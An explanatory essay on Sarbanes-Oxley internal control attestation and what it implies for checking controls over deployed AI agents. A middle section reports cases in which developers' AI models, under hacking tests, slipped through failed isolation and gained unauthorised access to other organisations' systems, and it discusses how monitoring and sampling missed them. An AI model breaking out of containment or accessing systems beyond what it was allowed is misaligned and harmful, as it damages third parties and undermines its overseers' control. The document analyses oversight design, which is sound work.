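# Attesting to the effectiveness of internal controls over deployed AI agents

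## Internal control attestation and what it would mean for AI agents

In an internal control attestation, an independent practitioner tests an organisation's internal controls against stated criteria and publishes an opinion on whether they are effective. Many US public companies have had to undergo one every year since 2004, but only for their controls over financial reporting. Companies now also deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing files. A company's claim that its agents are under control raises the questions of who checks the claim and whether this kind of checking works. Financial reporting offers two decades of experience with both questions.

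An internal control is a rule, check or technical limit that an organisation uses to prevent a stated kind of failure or to detect it in time. For example, a company's payment software may release a large payment only after one clerk has entered it and a second has approved it, so a careless or dishonest clerk cannot send it alone. A retailer that lets an AI agent handle refunds can use a similar control. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 by itself, and the payment system holds larger ones until a member of staff has reviewed and approved them.

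Both are preventive controls. If the retailer also compared each week's refunds with the goods customers returned, that would be a detective control, because it would find failures after they happened.

The two examples look much alike, which makes borrowing from accounting attractive. In each, the company can name the failure in advance (money leaves without a proper reason) and identify the check that should stop it, and an outsider can test whether the check works. For many of the things agents do, failure is harder to define in advance than it is for a refund.

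### From Enron to section 404

In late 2001 Enron, then the seventh largest company in the United States, announced a restatement of $1 billion in earnings. A restatement corrects financial statements that a company has already published. Six weeks later Enron was bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron in consulting and other non-audit fees than from the audit, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Race to Restore Confidence*. Restatements were widespread, with about one listed company in ten announcing at least one between January 1997 and June 2002.

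Oversight of auditors at the time was largely voluntary. The Public Oversight Board, founded in 1977, got most of its money from the accounting profession, had no legal authority and depended on the firms' cooperation. All five members resigned in January 2002, when the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, proposed a replacement for the board without consulting them.

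A reform bill passed a Senate committee that June and then stalled, with no floor time expected before September. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its 2001 earnings by more than $3.8 billion, a figure that eventually grew to $10 billion. The SEC Historical Society also recounts that one of WorldCom's internal auditors had raised the alarm that spring. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 in July, and President George W. Bush signed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* on 30 July.

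Section 404(a) of the act requires every annual report to contain an internal control report in which management accepts responsibility for "establishing and maintaining an adequate internal control structure" for financial reporting. Management must also assess whether those controls are effective as of the end of the fiscal year, and its published conclusion is called the management assessment.

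Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits a company's financial statements to "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management". Congress barred making the attestation a separate engagement, so the firm examines both the accounts and the controls in a single integrated audit. Smaller and newer companies need only the management assessment. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) estimates that a proposal the SEC published in May 2026 would leave about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed without a required attestation.

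Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace the audit profession's self-regulation. It is a private nonprofit, and the SEC approves its rules and budget. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, describes the board's four duties in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025): the PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects them, sets the standards they must follow, and investigates and punishes violations. A scheme for AI agents that copied only section 404(b) would lack this oversight of auditors.

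The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 of 2004, was expensive to follow and unpopular. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, a board member credited the early audits with the discovery and correction of "thousands of previously-undetected deficiencies" but conceded that the process had been highly controversial. That figure is a board member's description of the board's own programme, and it does not show how many of the deficiencies mattered. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with a risk-based one, Auditing Standard No. 5, which it now numbers AS 2201. When the SEC (2007) announced its approval, it presented the change as a way to reduce unnecessary costs, especially for smaller companies.

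Under the newer standard, the auditor starts from the financial statements, identifies where a serious error could arise, and tests the controls that bear on it. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) lists the requirements the PCAOB removed or relaxed. Auditors no longer had to evaluate how management reached its own conclusion about the controls. They could use what they had learned in earlier years, choose which company sites to test based on risk instead of coverage, and rely more on testing by the company's staff.

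One argument from that year matters a lot for AI agents. Several commenters told the SEC that auditors should not give an opinion directly on the controls, because the statute asks them to attest to management's assessment. They said a direct opinion goes too far and duplicates work. The SEC disagreed, saying that an auditor who only evaluates what management has done may not learn enough to know whether management's conclusion is correct. Since 2007 the auditor has therefore given one opinion, on the controls themselves.

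Anyone designing an attestation for agents faces the same choice. The attester can review whether the company followed a sensible procedure for checking its agents, or test whether the controls work. A review of procedure is cheaper, and most readers would probably mistake it for a test of the controls.

### What an opinion on controls means

The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201*, defines a control deficiency as a flaw in a control's design or operation that leaves staff unable to prevent or detect misstatements in time during their ordinary work. A design deficiency exists if the control is missing, or if it would not meet its objective even when everyone followed it. An operating deficiency exists if a well-designed control does not run as designed, or if the person in charge of it lacks the authority or competence to perform it properly.

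The refund agent could have either kind of deficiency. If the retailer set the $200 limit for refunds through its website but forgot to set it for refunds by telephone, the deficiency is in design. If the limit covers all refunds but the supervisor approves each request without reading it, the deficiency is in operation. An outsider who read only the company's written policy could find the missing telephone limit, but not the supervisor's failure to read the requests.

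A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that a material misstatement will get past the company's controls. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The PCAOB tells auditors that the severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a company can have a material weakness in a year when its published figures are entirely correct.

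The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) worded the test for a material weakness differently, as "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement. On paper the threshold was the same, although the 2004 wording sounds much stricter. Both versions refer to the same three-step scale in an accounting rule (remote, reasonably possible, probable), and both draw the line just above remote.

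A significant deficiency is more serious than an ordinary deficiency and less severe than a material weakness, "yet important enough to merit attention" from the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. The auditor reports it in writing to the audit committee, the group of directors responsible for that oversight, but need not tell the public. Auditors also have no duty to search for problems less severe than a material weakness. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion even with a fair number of known, lesser faults.

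The auditor seeks reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, *AS 1000*, describes as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". In an audit of controls, this means a high level of assurance that the auditor will detect any material weaknesses. The PCAOB does not attach a percentage to this level of assurance.

If even one material weakness exists, neither management nor the auditor may call the controls effective, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion, which is a published conclusion that the controls are not effective. There is no intermediate grade, so a company with one material weakness receives the same opinion as a company with nine, though the full report identifies the weaknesses. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor gives no opinion or withdraws.

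The opinion also covers the controls as of a single day, the end of the fiscal year. The auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before that day, but that period may be shorter than the year. Suppose a control fails from January to August, and in September the company replaces it with one that works. With enough time to test the replacement, the auditor can find the controls effective at 31 December, and the PCAOB does not require a test of the old control for this opinion. The auditor must also warn in the report that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

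This makes some sense for accounts, because the balance sheet has the same date and staff can still correct an error from March before the annual figures go out. But if an agent wrongly deletes a customer's files in March, a sound control in December does not restore them.

### How agents differ from accounts

The year-end date is one of several features of section 404 that fit accounts better than agents. Behind them lie three differences.

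| | Controls over accounts | Controls over AI agents | What this leaves an attester to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A misstatement under generally accepted accounting principles | No settled definition; each company decides which actions count as failures | Which failures the controls must stop, in writing, before any test |
| Pace of change | Usually slow, with much the same process from one year to the next | Frequent, as developers update models and companies alter instructions and tools | How long a test result stays valid |
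| Repeatability | Staff and software mostly repeat set steps | The same request can lead to different actions | How many trials to run, and under what conditions |

The first difference, the lack of shared rules for what counts as a failure, seems the hardest to get around. US accountants share a large body of rules, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) can list the causes of a misstatement in one line: mathematical error, misapplied accounting principles, or fraud. No comparable rules cover an agent's actions. A refund outside the written policy may be a failure at one retailer and good customer service at another. More testing does not help, because testers have to know what a failure looks like before they can count failures.

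The difference in repeatability between accounting controls and AI agents is easy to overstate, because accounting controls depend on people, who also vary. The PCAOB lists lapses of judgment, collusion and improper override by management among the inherent limits of any system of such controls, and it accepts that a control can be effective without working every time.

An attester would also be testing the control rather than the agent. A payment system that holds every refund above $200 does so however the agent behaves. Variability becomes a problem when the control depends on judgment, as when a second AI model checks the agent's actions for suspicious ones or a supervisor has to decide on 400 approval requests in one morning.

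Frequent change is also a problem of degree, though a large one. Section 404 rests on the assumption that a company tested in the autumn is recognisably the same at year-end, and auditors have procedures to cover the gap. If the model underneath an agent changes between testing and year-end, the earlier results may describe a system that is no longer in use.

### Agents in the books and agents everywhere else

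The question of how section 404 applies when a company uses AI agents in its bookkeeping is easy to confuse with the broader question of how anyone could attest to the controls on agents, whatever work they do.

When an agent matches invoices to payments or drafts ledger entries, the controls over it are controls over financial reporting, so section 404 already covers them, as it does the rest of the accounting system. If an outside vendor's service is part of that system, the company's auditor must consider the vendor's activities. A report from the vendor's own auditor can provide the evidence, but only if that auditor tested whether the controls operated and did not just describe them.

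One PCAOB allowance for automated controls is awkward to apply to AI agents. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control can rely on that result in later years without repeating the test, so long as the program has not changed and the company's general controls over its software still work. The PCAOB reasons that automated controls are not subject to human lapses. The allowance suits stable programs, and the PCAOB considers it especially apt for purchased software whose code customers cannot alter. When an agent runs on a vendor's hosted model, however, the vendor's sole control over the model can weigh against relying on earlier tests, because the vendor can change the model and the customer may struggle to show that it stayed the same.

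These are problems for accountants to work out within the existing regime, but the general question falls mostly outside it. Most US companies base their assessments on the framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). The framework distinguishes controls that affect a company's operations, its compliance with the law and its financial reporting. Section 404 covers only financial reporting, as the PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* points out.

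Section 404 also covers a control aimed at operations if it could materially affect the financial statements, and controls against unauthorised use of the company's assets if that use could materially affect them. Whether the $200 refund limit falls under section 404 might therefore depend on whether the retailer's refunds are large enough to matter to its accounts.

But an agent can do serious harm without making the accounts inaccurate. It might send a patient's records to the wrong person, or shut down a system that other people depend on. If the company then pays compensation and books the payment correctly, its financial statements are accurate and its controls over financial reporting have worked as section 404 requires. Attesting to the controls that should have stopped the agent would take a separate scheme. Section 404 is useful to that scheme's designers mainly as a precedent, because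 managers and auditors have graded controls under it for two decades and researchers have been able to compare the grades with the errors that later came to light.

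## What management finds when it assesses its own controls

Nearly every US public company publishes a management assessment, and for most exempt companies it is the only opinion on the controls that investors get. Readers cannot tell from the assessments alone how good they are, because a company with no material weakness and one that has missed a weakness publish the same conclusion. To judge the assessments, someone else has to look for weaknesses in the same companies.

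At companies subject to section 404(b), the auditor also assesses the internal controls. In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), the accounting researchers Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used private files from several audit firms to see whether management or the auditor had found each deficiency. The files dated from 2004 and 2005, the first years of the requirement, and covered companies with revenues of $1 billion or less. Auditors had found 72% of the deficiencies, according to *Why We Need Independent Auditors*, a summary from Bentley University, where both researchers worked.

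Carcello (2012) testified to a House subcommittee, in *Statement of Joseph V. Carcello*, that auditors found about 75% of the deficiencies companies had not yet fixed. Leaving out fixed deficiencies could make the comparison unfair to management, which gets no credit for problems it found and fixed before year-end. Suppose companies had fixed a quarter of all detected deficiencies by then, management had found every one of those, and auditors had found three quarters of the rest. Auditors would still have found 56% of the total, a smaller majority.

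The 72% is the auditors' share of the deficiencies that somebody found, not of all those that existed, because no file records the ones that everybody missed. If auditors found 72 deficiencies, management found 28, and another 100 went unnoticed, auditors would have caught 36% of the total and management 14%.

If management found 28% of the known deficiencies, it found at most 28% of all deficiencies (or 44% in the example with early fixes). There is no similar way to tell how well the auditors did.

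Bedard and Graham point out that management did this poorly even though it knew the auditors would soon run their own tests. Some managers may have left the searching to the auditors, whom they were paying anyway, despite the risk of embarrassment. In that case, the figures understate what management could find if it had to. Companies were also new to the work in 2004 and have had two decades of practice since.

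### How management grades what it finds

When management did find a deficiency, it tended to rate the problem as less severe than the auditor did, and Carcello told the subcommittee that auditors frequently overrode management's rating. The rating determines what the public learns, because a significant deficiency need not be disclosed beyond management, the auditor and the audit committee.

SEC staff reached a similar conclusion in an April 2011 study, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Report Recommends No New SOX 404(b) Exemptions* (2011). Companies had initially given lower ratings to most of the deficiencies that auditors rated as significant or material. But the staff were reviewing earlier research, so this may be Bedard and Graham's result repeated rather than separate evidence.

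This doesn't prove that the auditors' ratings were right, because an auditor can be blamed for rating a weakness too leniently and has less to lose from being too strict. But at an exempt company, nobody tests management's ratings as part of an audit of the controls, so any leniency is more likely to go uncorrected.

Auditors' control tests, rather than management's own assessments, turned up a significant share of the problems in recording revenue and in the control environment, meaning the conduct, competence and oversight of the people at the top. These deficiencies matter because, as Carcello noted, fraud often goes with a weak control environment, and revenue is the account that fraudsters most often misstate. Managers who assess the control environment are assessing themselves, so it is not surprising that outsiders did better there.

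The SEC staff's review also found that control tests exposed more weaknesses than substantive tests, which check the figures themselves. The same is probably true for the retailer's refund agent. If staff check last month's refunds and find them all correct, they may have learned only that no customer asked for too much. They would learn more about the limit by submitting a $500 request and seeing whether the payment system holds it.

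### What happens without an auditor

Exempt companies are a better guide to how a self-assessment performs alone, but they are harder to study because no auditor has given an opinion on their controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, therefore inferred misreporting when a company disclosed effective controls but other evidence pointed to ineffective ones. Some of the companies they identified may not have misreported.

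Of the exempt companies that reported effective controls, about 9.3% probably had ineffective ones, according to a summary of the paper on freewritings.law. Ge and colleagues estimate that attestation lowers the rate to 5.8%, a reduction of somewhat more than a third. A wrong self-assessment is not necessarily dishonest, since management may have looked for problems and found none, or hardly looked.

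The paper then compares what the exemption saved with what it cost between 2007 and 2014:

| | Amount | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million | Shareholders of all exempt companies gain |
| Lower operating performance, because companies left weaknesses unfixed | $719 million | Shareholders of the misreporting companies pay |
| Delayed fall in market value, because companies did not disclose ineffective controls | $935 million | Shareholders of the misreporting companies pay, in particular those who bought before the fall |

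The safer comparison is $719 million against $388 million, which still goes against the exemption. Adding the $935 million to reach $1.65 billion would combine two different kinds of cost. The $719 million is earnings the companies lost, while the $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices. Much of that fall is a transfer between investors, because those who bought before it overpaid those who sold. It may also partly reflect the same lost earnings.

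Both figures are uncertain. Ge and colleagues derived the $719 million from the later earnings of companies they only suspected. Auditors rarely bill separately for section 404(b) work, so the researchers estimated the saving by comparing fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies. Their estimate also leaves out the time that managers and staff would have spent with the auditors, which GAO lists among the benefits of exemption. Including that time would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

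The distribution of gains and losses explains much of the politics. The 5,302 exempt companies in the sample save an average of about $73,000 each over the whole period, and every company can see the saving in its budget. The losses fall on a minority of companies, whose shareholders do not know in advance that they will be affected. An investor with a small stake in every exempt company would probably have preferred attestation, while nearly every individual company would prefer the exemption.

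The trade-off looks worse for AI agents, because the people harmed may not be shareholders. A company saves money by skipping an outside check on its agents, but if an agent then leaks a patient's records, much of the harm falls on the patient, who got none of the savings.

### Why admitting to weaknesses does not prove candour

Some evidence seems to contradict the idea that managers overlook or play down their weaknesses when no auditor checks them. GAO reviewed the causes that companies gave for a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%).

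The difference may not be real. GAO cautions against generalising from this sample, and in groups this small a gap of 14 percentage points could easily be chance. If it is real, the most likely reason is that exempt companies are generally smaller, and small companies tend to have worse controls. Carcello cites research showing that companies with serious, company-wide control problems tend to be smaller and younger. Reports for 2021 fit this explanation. Management assessments cover exempt companies, while auditor assessments mostly do not. In Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, a lack of trained accounting staff appeared in 71.5% of adverse management assessments and 48.7% of adverse auditor assessments. A company with three people in its finance department will struggle to have different people enter and approve each payment, and that weakness is hard to hide.

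A high rate of admitted material weaknesses is weak evidence of candour. If 30 of 100 small companies had a material weakness and 22 admitted it, while 6 of 100 large companies had one and 5 admitted it, the small companies would report weaknesses more than four times as often. But those with a weakness would also be more likely to keep quiet about it (8 of 30, compared with 1 of 6).

Exempt companies still have an outside auditor for their accounts. If that auditor comes across a material weakness or a significant deficiency during the audit, it must tell management and the audit committee in writing. Some problems therefore appear in a management assessment because an auditor found them. Companies that run AI agents have no equivalent annual audit in which an outsider might come across a problem.

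GAO's sample is also limited because every company in it had already admitted to an error in its accounts. After that, it is hard to maintain that the controls were effective, and 93 of the 100 companies did not claim this. The sample shows what management concedes after an error, whereas a self-assessment is meant to find the weakness first. Rice and Weber found that most restating companies with control weaknesses had not reported them while the errors were occurring.

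### What two AI developers found in their own records

There seems to be no study of AI agents comparable to Bedard and Graham's. The nearest evidence is from July 2026, when two AI developers discovered that models they were testing for hacking ability, without the usual safeguards, had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither case arose from customers' use of the models.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The isolation of the test environment, the control that should have kept the models off the internet, had failed. Hugging Face detected the activity on its own systems and stopped it. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed a problem internally.

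OpenAI published a fuller account five weeks later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, nearly eight weeks before the 19 July alert that led to the discovery. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the affected system and let testing resume. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour, but did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

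In the language of section 404, OpenAI had a deficiency in design because it left the tests out of its monitoring. The monitors could not have caught anything in the tests, however well they worked elsewhere. The warning that never reached the right people looks more like a deficiency in operation.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner's misconfigured test environment had left internet access open, although both Anthropic and the partner believed it was closed. The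 two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

This result is uncomfortable for self-assessment because the evidence was in Anthropic's own records for about three months, and the company found it within a day or so of starting to look. More favourably, the company found and then published incidents that even the victims had missed, which an outsider without access to the records could not have done.

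The Office of Rep. Casar, in a letter to Anthropic, takes the harsher view that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to rebut, since the review began only after another company's disclosure. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that the public knows about these failures only because the companies involved chose to reveal them. They want licensed outside verifiers, so they have a position to defend, but their point seems right. It also means these cases cannot show how common such failures are, because companies that looked and kept quiet, or never looked, are missing from the evidence.

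### What would have found them sooner

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its work on containing and monitoring agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A routine self-assessment would have caught some of this earlier, but only if it had gone well beyond checking that existing controls were working. It would first have needed a complete list of the places where agents run, including at contractors. An assessor who starts from the list of monitored systems will find only that those systems are monitored.

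The assessor would also have had to test the barrier. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but nobody had properly checked whether that was true. A staff member would have found out within minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Anthropic lists such checks, done before testing begins, among the measures that would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

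Checking for known faults would not have been enough at OpenAI, which says it had tested and validated its isolation, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. Catching such cases requires a detective control, such as monitoring while the agent works, and a rule about who must act on an alert. When one of its most severe alerts is raised, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

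Management must also decide how many records to read. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Sampling finds common failures well but often misses rare ones. The three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 40% of the runs. Choosing the riskiest runs would improve the odds if the assessor could identify them. Screening every run seems more sensible, since software can now do the first reading.

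Even a full search can miss incidents if the company hasn't identified everything it needs to search. In September Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that it had asked to investigate. This incident, the oldest, had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. Because Anthropic found the January incident while preparing for METR's investigation, the case suggests that an outside investigation can be useful even before it starts.

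Anthropic also changed its mind about how serious the incidents were. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence against this and had behaved recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. Its first assessment may reflect the same tendency as in Bedard and Graham's study, where managers underrated the severity of the problems they found themselves. But this is a single case, and Anthropic corrected itself publicly and attributed its first reading to the need to disclose quickly.

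It is uncertain how much of this applies to a company that only uses agents. Anthropic later tested the safeguards it ships with its products and found that one set would have blocked all three of the original incidents and another set would have blocked two. A retailer's refund agent has no instructions to attack anything, so it should fail in this way much less often. But the retailer probably keeps poorer records than an AI developer and has fewer people who can read them. If its agent did something similar in April, there might be no records to search in July.

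## Whether an outside audit catches more

Auditors found most of the deficiencies in Bedard and Graham's files, but those files can't be used to count the weaknesses that everyone missed. Restatements reveal some of them, often years later. When a company corrects an accounting error caused by weak controls, researchers can check whether the control reports it published at the time warned investors.

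Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose accounting errors they could link to control weaknesses. Every company therefore had a weakness to report, but only 32.4% reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The rest told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed.

The share of companies with weaknesses that gave a warning also fell over time, which casts doubt on an encouraging trend from the same years. In the data collected for *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015), 16.5% of auditors' opinions on controls were adverse for 2004 and only 7.3% for 2007. Companies had probably fixed many weaknesses by then, but repairs alone don't obviously explain why companies that still had weaknesses reported them less often.

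### Which companies stayed silent

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report their control weaknesses if they needed outside capital, were large, paid their auditor more for non-audit work, or used one of the largest audit firms. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses if they were in poor financial health, had previously disclosed control problems or restatements, had an auditor who put in more effort, or had recently changed their auditor or management.

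Incentives seem to explain much of this. A company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from an adverse opinion, while one that disclosed problems last year has less reputation to protect. A new finance director can blame problems on a predecessor. The result for non-audit fees is reminiscent of Arthur Andersen, which earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing it.

These are only associations, and some can be explained without assuming that a company concealed anything. A large company has more controls and more places where a weakness can go unnoticed, so it may fail to report a weakness simply because it hasn't found it. Rice and Weber are also wary of their own result for the largest audit firms, because auditors influence whether a restatement happens. If a large audit firm gets most errors corrected before publication, the sample will contain only the ones it missed, and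 its record will look worse than it is.

### What restatements leave out

It is tempting to read the 32.4% as the share of weaknesses that an audit catches, but it could be far from that. Suppose that 100 companies have a material weakness early in the year:

| What happens to the weakness | Companies | Later restate | Restate after giving a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management or the auditor finds it, and the company fixes it before year-end | 50 | 0 | 0 |
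| Management or the auditor finds it, and the company reports it at year-end | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody finds it | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 5 |

Of the 15 companies that restate, 5 (33%) had warned investors, which is close to Rice and Weber's figure. Management and the auditors had found 70 of the 100 weaknesses. If the auditors found 50 of those 70, their share would also be close to the 72% of known deficiencies in Bedard and Graham's study. Both percentages can hold because the 33% is a share of companies that restated, while the 72% is a share of problems that somebody found.

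The audit's main success is the 50 companies that fixed their weaknesses, but a sample of restatements excludes them because they had no error to correct.

But real audits could find far fewer than 70% of weaknesses and still produce the 33% figure. If only 10 companies had fixed their weaknesses and 70 weaknesses had gone unnoticed, the detection rate would be 30%, and the same 15 restatements would again give 33%. Rice and Weber's result is therefore compatible with a good audit or a poor one, but it does show that investors in most of these companies got no warning from a process meant to warn them.

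Hindsight also makes auditors' misses look worse, because a restatement can make a company's controls seem to have been weak even if a competent auditor would have judged them sound at the time. Other misses were plainly the auditor's failure. *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka) traces a significant part of the problem to auditors who did not identify the relevant controls.

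Audits can look much more accurate when the count includes all companies, not just those with a material weakness. In the foreword to Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, the head of the audit profession's trade body takes comfort that management and auditors assessed controls appropriately in the "overwhelming majority of cases". This and Rice and Weber's finding can both be true, because most companies have no material weakness in a given year. If 90 companies in 100 have none, an auditor who passed all 100 without checking their controls would be right 90% of the time.

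Restatement rates also leave out errors that nobody has discovered, so a low rate may reflect good accounts or poor detection. According to SEC officials cited in GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), errors at exempt and non-exempt companies could differ in how likely they were to be discovered, and how quickly.

Judging an attestation scheme for AI agents by counting incidents would raise the same problem. A company that keeps thorough records will find more of its agents' failures than one that keeps none, so it will look worse.

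### Whether adverse opinions mean anything

Even if auditors miss many weaknesses, the ones they report could still be informative. Donelson and colleagues tested this by asking whether fraud is more likely to be revealed after an adverse opinion. They collected 14,093 opinions by auditors for 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse, and looked for frauds revealed within three years of each. They counted a case as fraud if it involved an allegation of intent and led to a settled shareholder lawsuit over the accounts or to action by the SEC or the Department of Justice. They found 127 such cases, 115 of which named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

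The researchers left out frauds that emerged within a week of the opinion. Auditors often report a material weakness because a fraud has just surfaced, and those reports can't be counted as predictions of the fraud.

After adjustment for size, losses, growth and other company characteristics, a company was an estimated 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud revealed after an adverse opinion, a large increase on the overall rate of 1.6%. In a second test, which paired each company that had a material weakness with a similar one that had none, fraud was revealed at 2.49% of the companies with a weakness and 0.92% of those without.

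The second comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Its comparison group included only companies that reported no material weakness in any year of the study. Most companies report a material weakness after a fraud comes out, so this rule would have excluded some companies whose frauds had followed a clean opinion. Fraud followed about 1.5% of all clean opinions.

A widely repeated figure from this work, that almost 30% of frauds followed a reported material weakness, is best treated as an upper limit. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), a press release for the published version, bases it on 36 of 127 frauds. But the 36 appear to be company-years, in which a single fraud can count more than once, and dividing by the matching total of 225 company-years gives 16%. Only about 2.4% of the roughly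 1,500 adverse opinions preceded a fraud. The press release mistakenly gives that number as 127, which is the total number of frauds, most of which followed clean opinions.

An adverse opinion is a real but weak warning of fraud. About 98 in 100 adverse opinions were not linked to any revealed fraud, and most frauds came after a clean opinion.

### Company-wide weaknesses

The more useful result may be that Donelson and colleagues found the link with fraud only for weaknesses that affect the whole company, such as too few trained accountants or an internal audit team that barely functions, and not for those that affect a single account or process, such as the way a company values its stock. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor gave the adverse opinion, and only five of these had a reported weakness in the part of the accounts where the fraud took place.

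The researchers' explanation is that weak controls give managers more opportunity to commit fraud. A senior manager who wants to falsify the accounts can usually get around a control on one process, but will find it harder in a company with competent accountants and an active internal audit team. The alternative explanation is that bad managers tolerate weak controls and also commit fraud, without one causing the other. If so, a weakness should also predict frauds that start later, and it did not. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only about nine cases involved later frauds.

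The study also found signs that companies with adverse opinions had more fraud to find, and that the opinions did not merely attract investigators who then found frauds that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. Only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the reported weakness, and dropping those three did not change the result. Companies with adverse opinions also had more of the accounting patterns that tend to accompany fraud, such as unusual sales growth.

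A clean opinion may not be reliable proof that a company has repaired its controls. Of 35 cases in which an adverse opinion came before a fraud, 18 had a clean opinion by the time the fraud came out. Donelson and colleagues suggest that management may do enough to satisfy the auditor without fully fixing the problem.

For AI agents, a company-wide weakness might be that nobody has a complete list of the agents in use, or that nobody has the authority to stop one. The evidence on fraud is a reason for an attester not to treat these weaknesses as minor compared with a broken payment limit. That evidence applies only partly to agents, because Donelson and colleagues studied deliberate deception by executives, and an agent can fail without anyone intending it.

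When an auditor attests to a company's internal controls, management and the auditor nearly always publish the same conclusion, because each learns what the other has found. Their conclusions therefore don't show whether the auditor caught more than management would have alone. To isolate the audit's contribution, researchers have to compare companies with and without an attestation.

### What simple comparisons show

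In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies from the outside audit of internal controls if the shares held by outside investors, known as the public float, were worth less than $75 million. It also ordered the SEC to study how to reduce costs for companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million and, according to *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float* (Posner, 2011), whether an exemption would encourage companies of that size to list their shares in the United States.

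SEC staff supported attestation in an April 2011 report. They concluded that auditors' tests had generally led to the disclosure of deficiencies that management had not previously disclosed, and that attestation seemed to make both control reports and accounts more reliable. According to a summary by the Center for Audit Quality (2011), the auditors' trade body, the staff found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection. They also did not find that an exemption would, by itself, bring more companies to the stock market.

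The staff had fairly direct evidence on disclosure, including Bedard and Graham's. The staff's conclusion about the accounts is harder to support, because companies with an attestation differ from exempt companies in many other ways. Two years later, GAO found that, on average, exempt companies were 60% of all companies and almost 64% of those that restated between 2005 and 2011, which implies that their restatement rate was roughly a fifth higher than that of non-exempt companies. GAO also cites a 2009 Audit Analytics study of companies that reported effective controls, in which those without an attestation restated 46% more often.

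Differences in company size could explain both gaps. In its proposal to exempt more companies, the SEC (2026) reports that in recent years management found ineffective controls at about 42% of companies in the smallest size category, whose auditors need not attest, 16% in the middle category and 5% in the largest. Companies in the middle and largest categories generally need an attestation, so attestation cannot explain why the middle group reports ineffective controls three times as often. If size or resources explain that difference, they probably also explain a good part of the gap with exempt companies.

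The same goes for how long weaknesses last. Among companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024, more than two thirds of the smallest had done so for four years in a row, compared with about 30% of those in the middle category and 11% of the largest. An auditor's yearly adverse opinion may well push companies to fix their weaknesses, but large companies can also hire more accountants, which small ones often can't afford to do.

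Companies that volunteer for attestation restate less often than other exempt companies, but this comparison is not fair either, because a company with good controls has less to fear from an audit and is more likely to ask for one.

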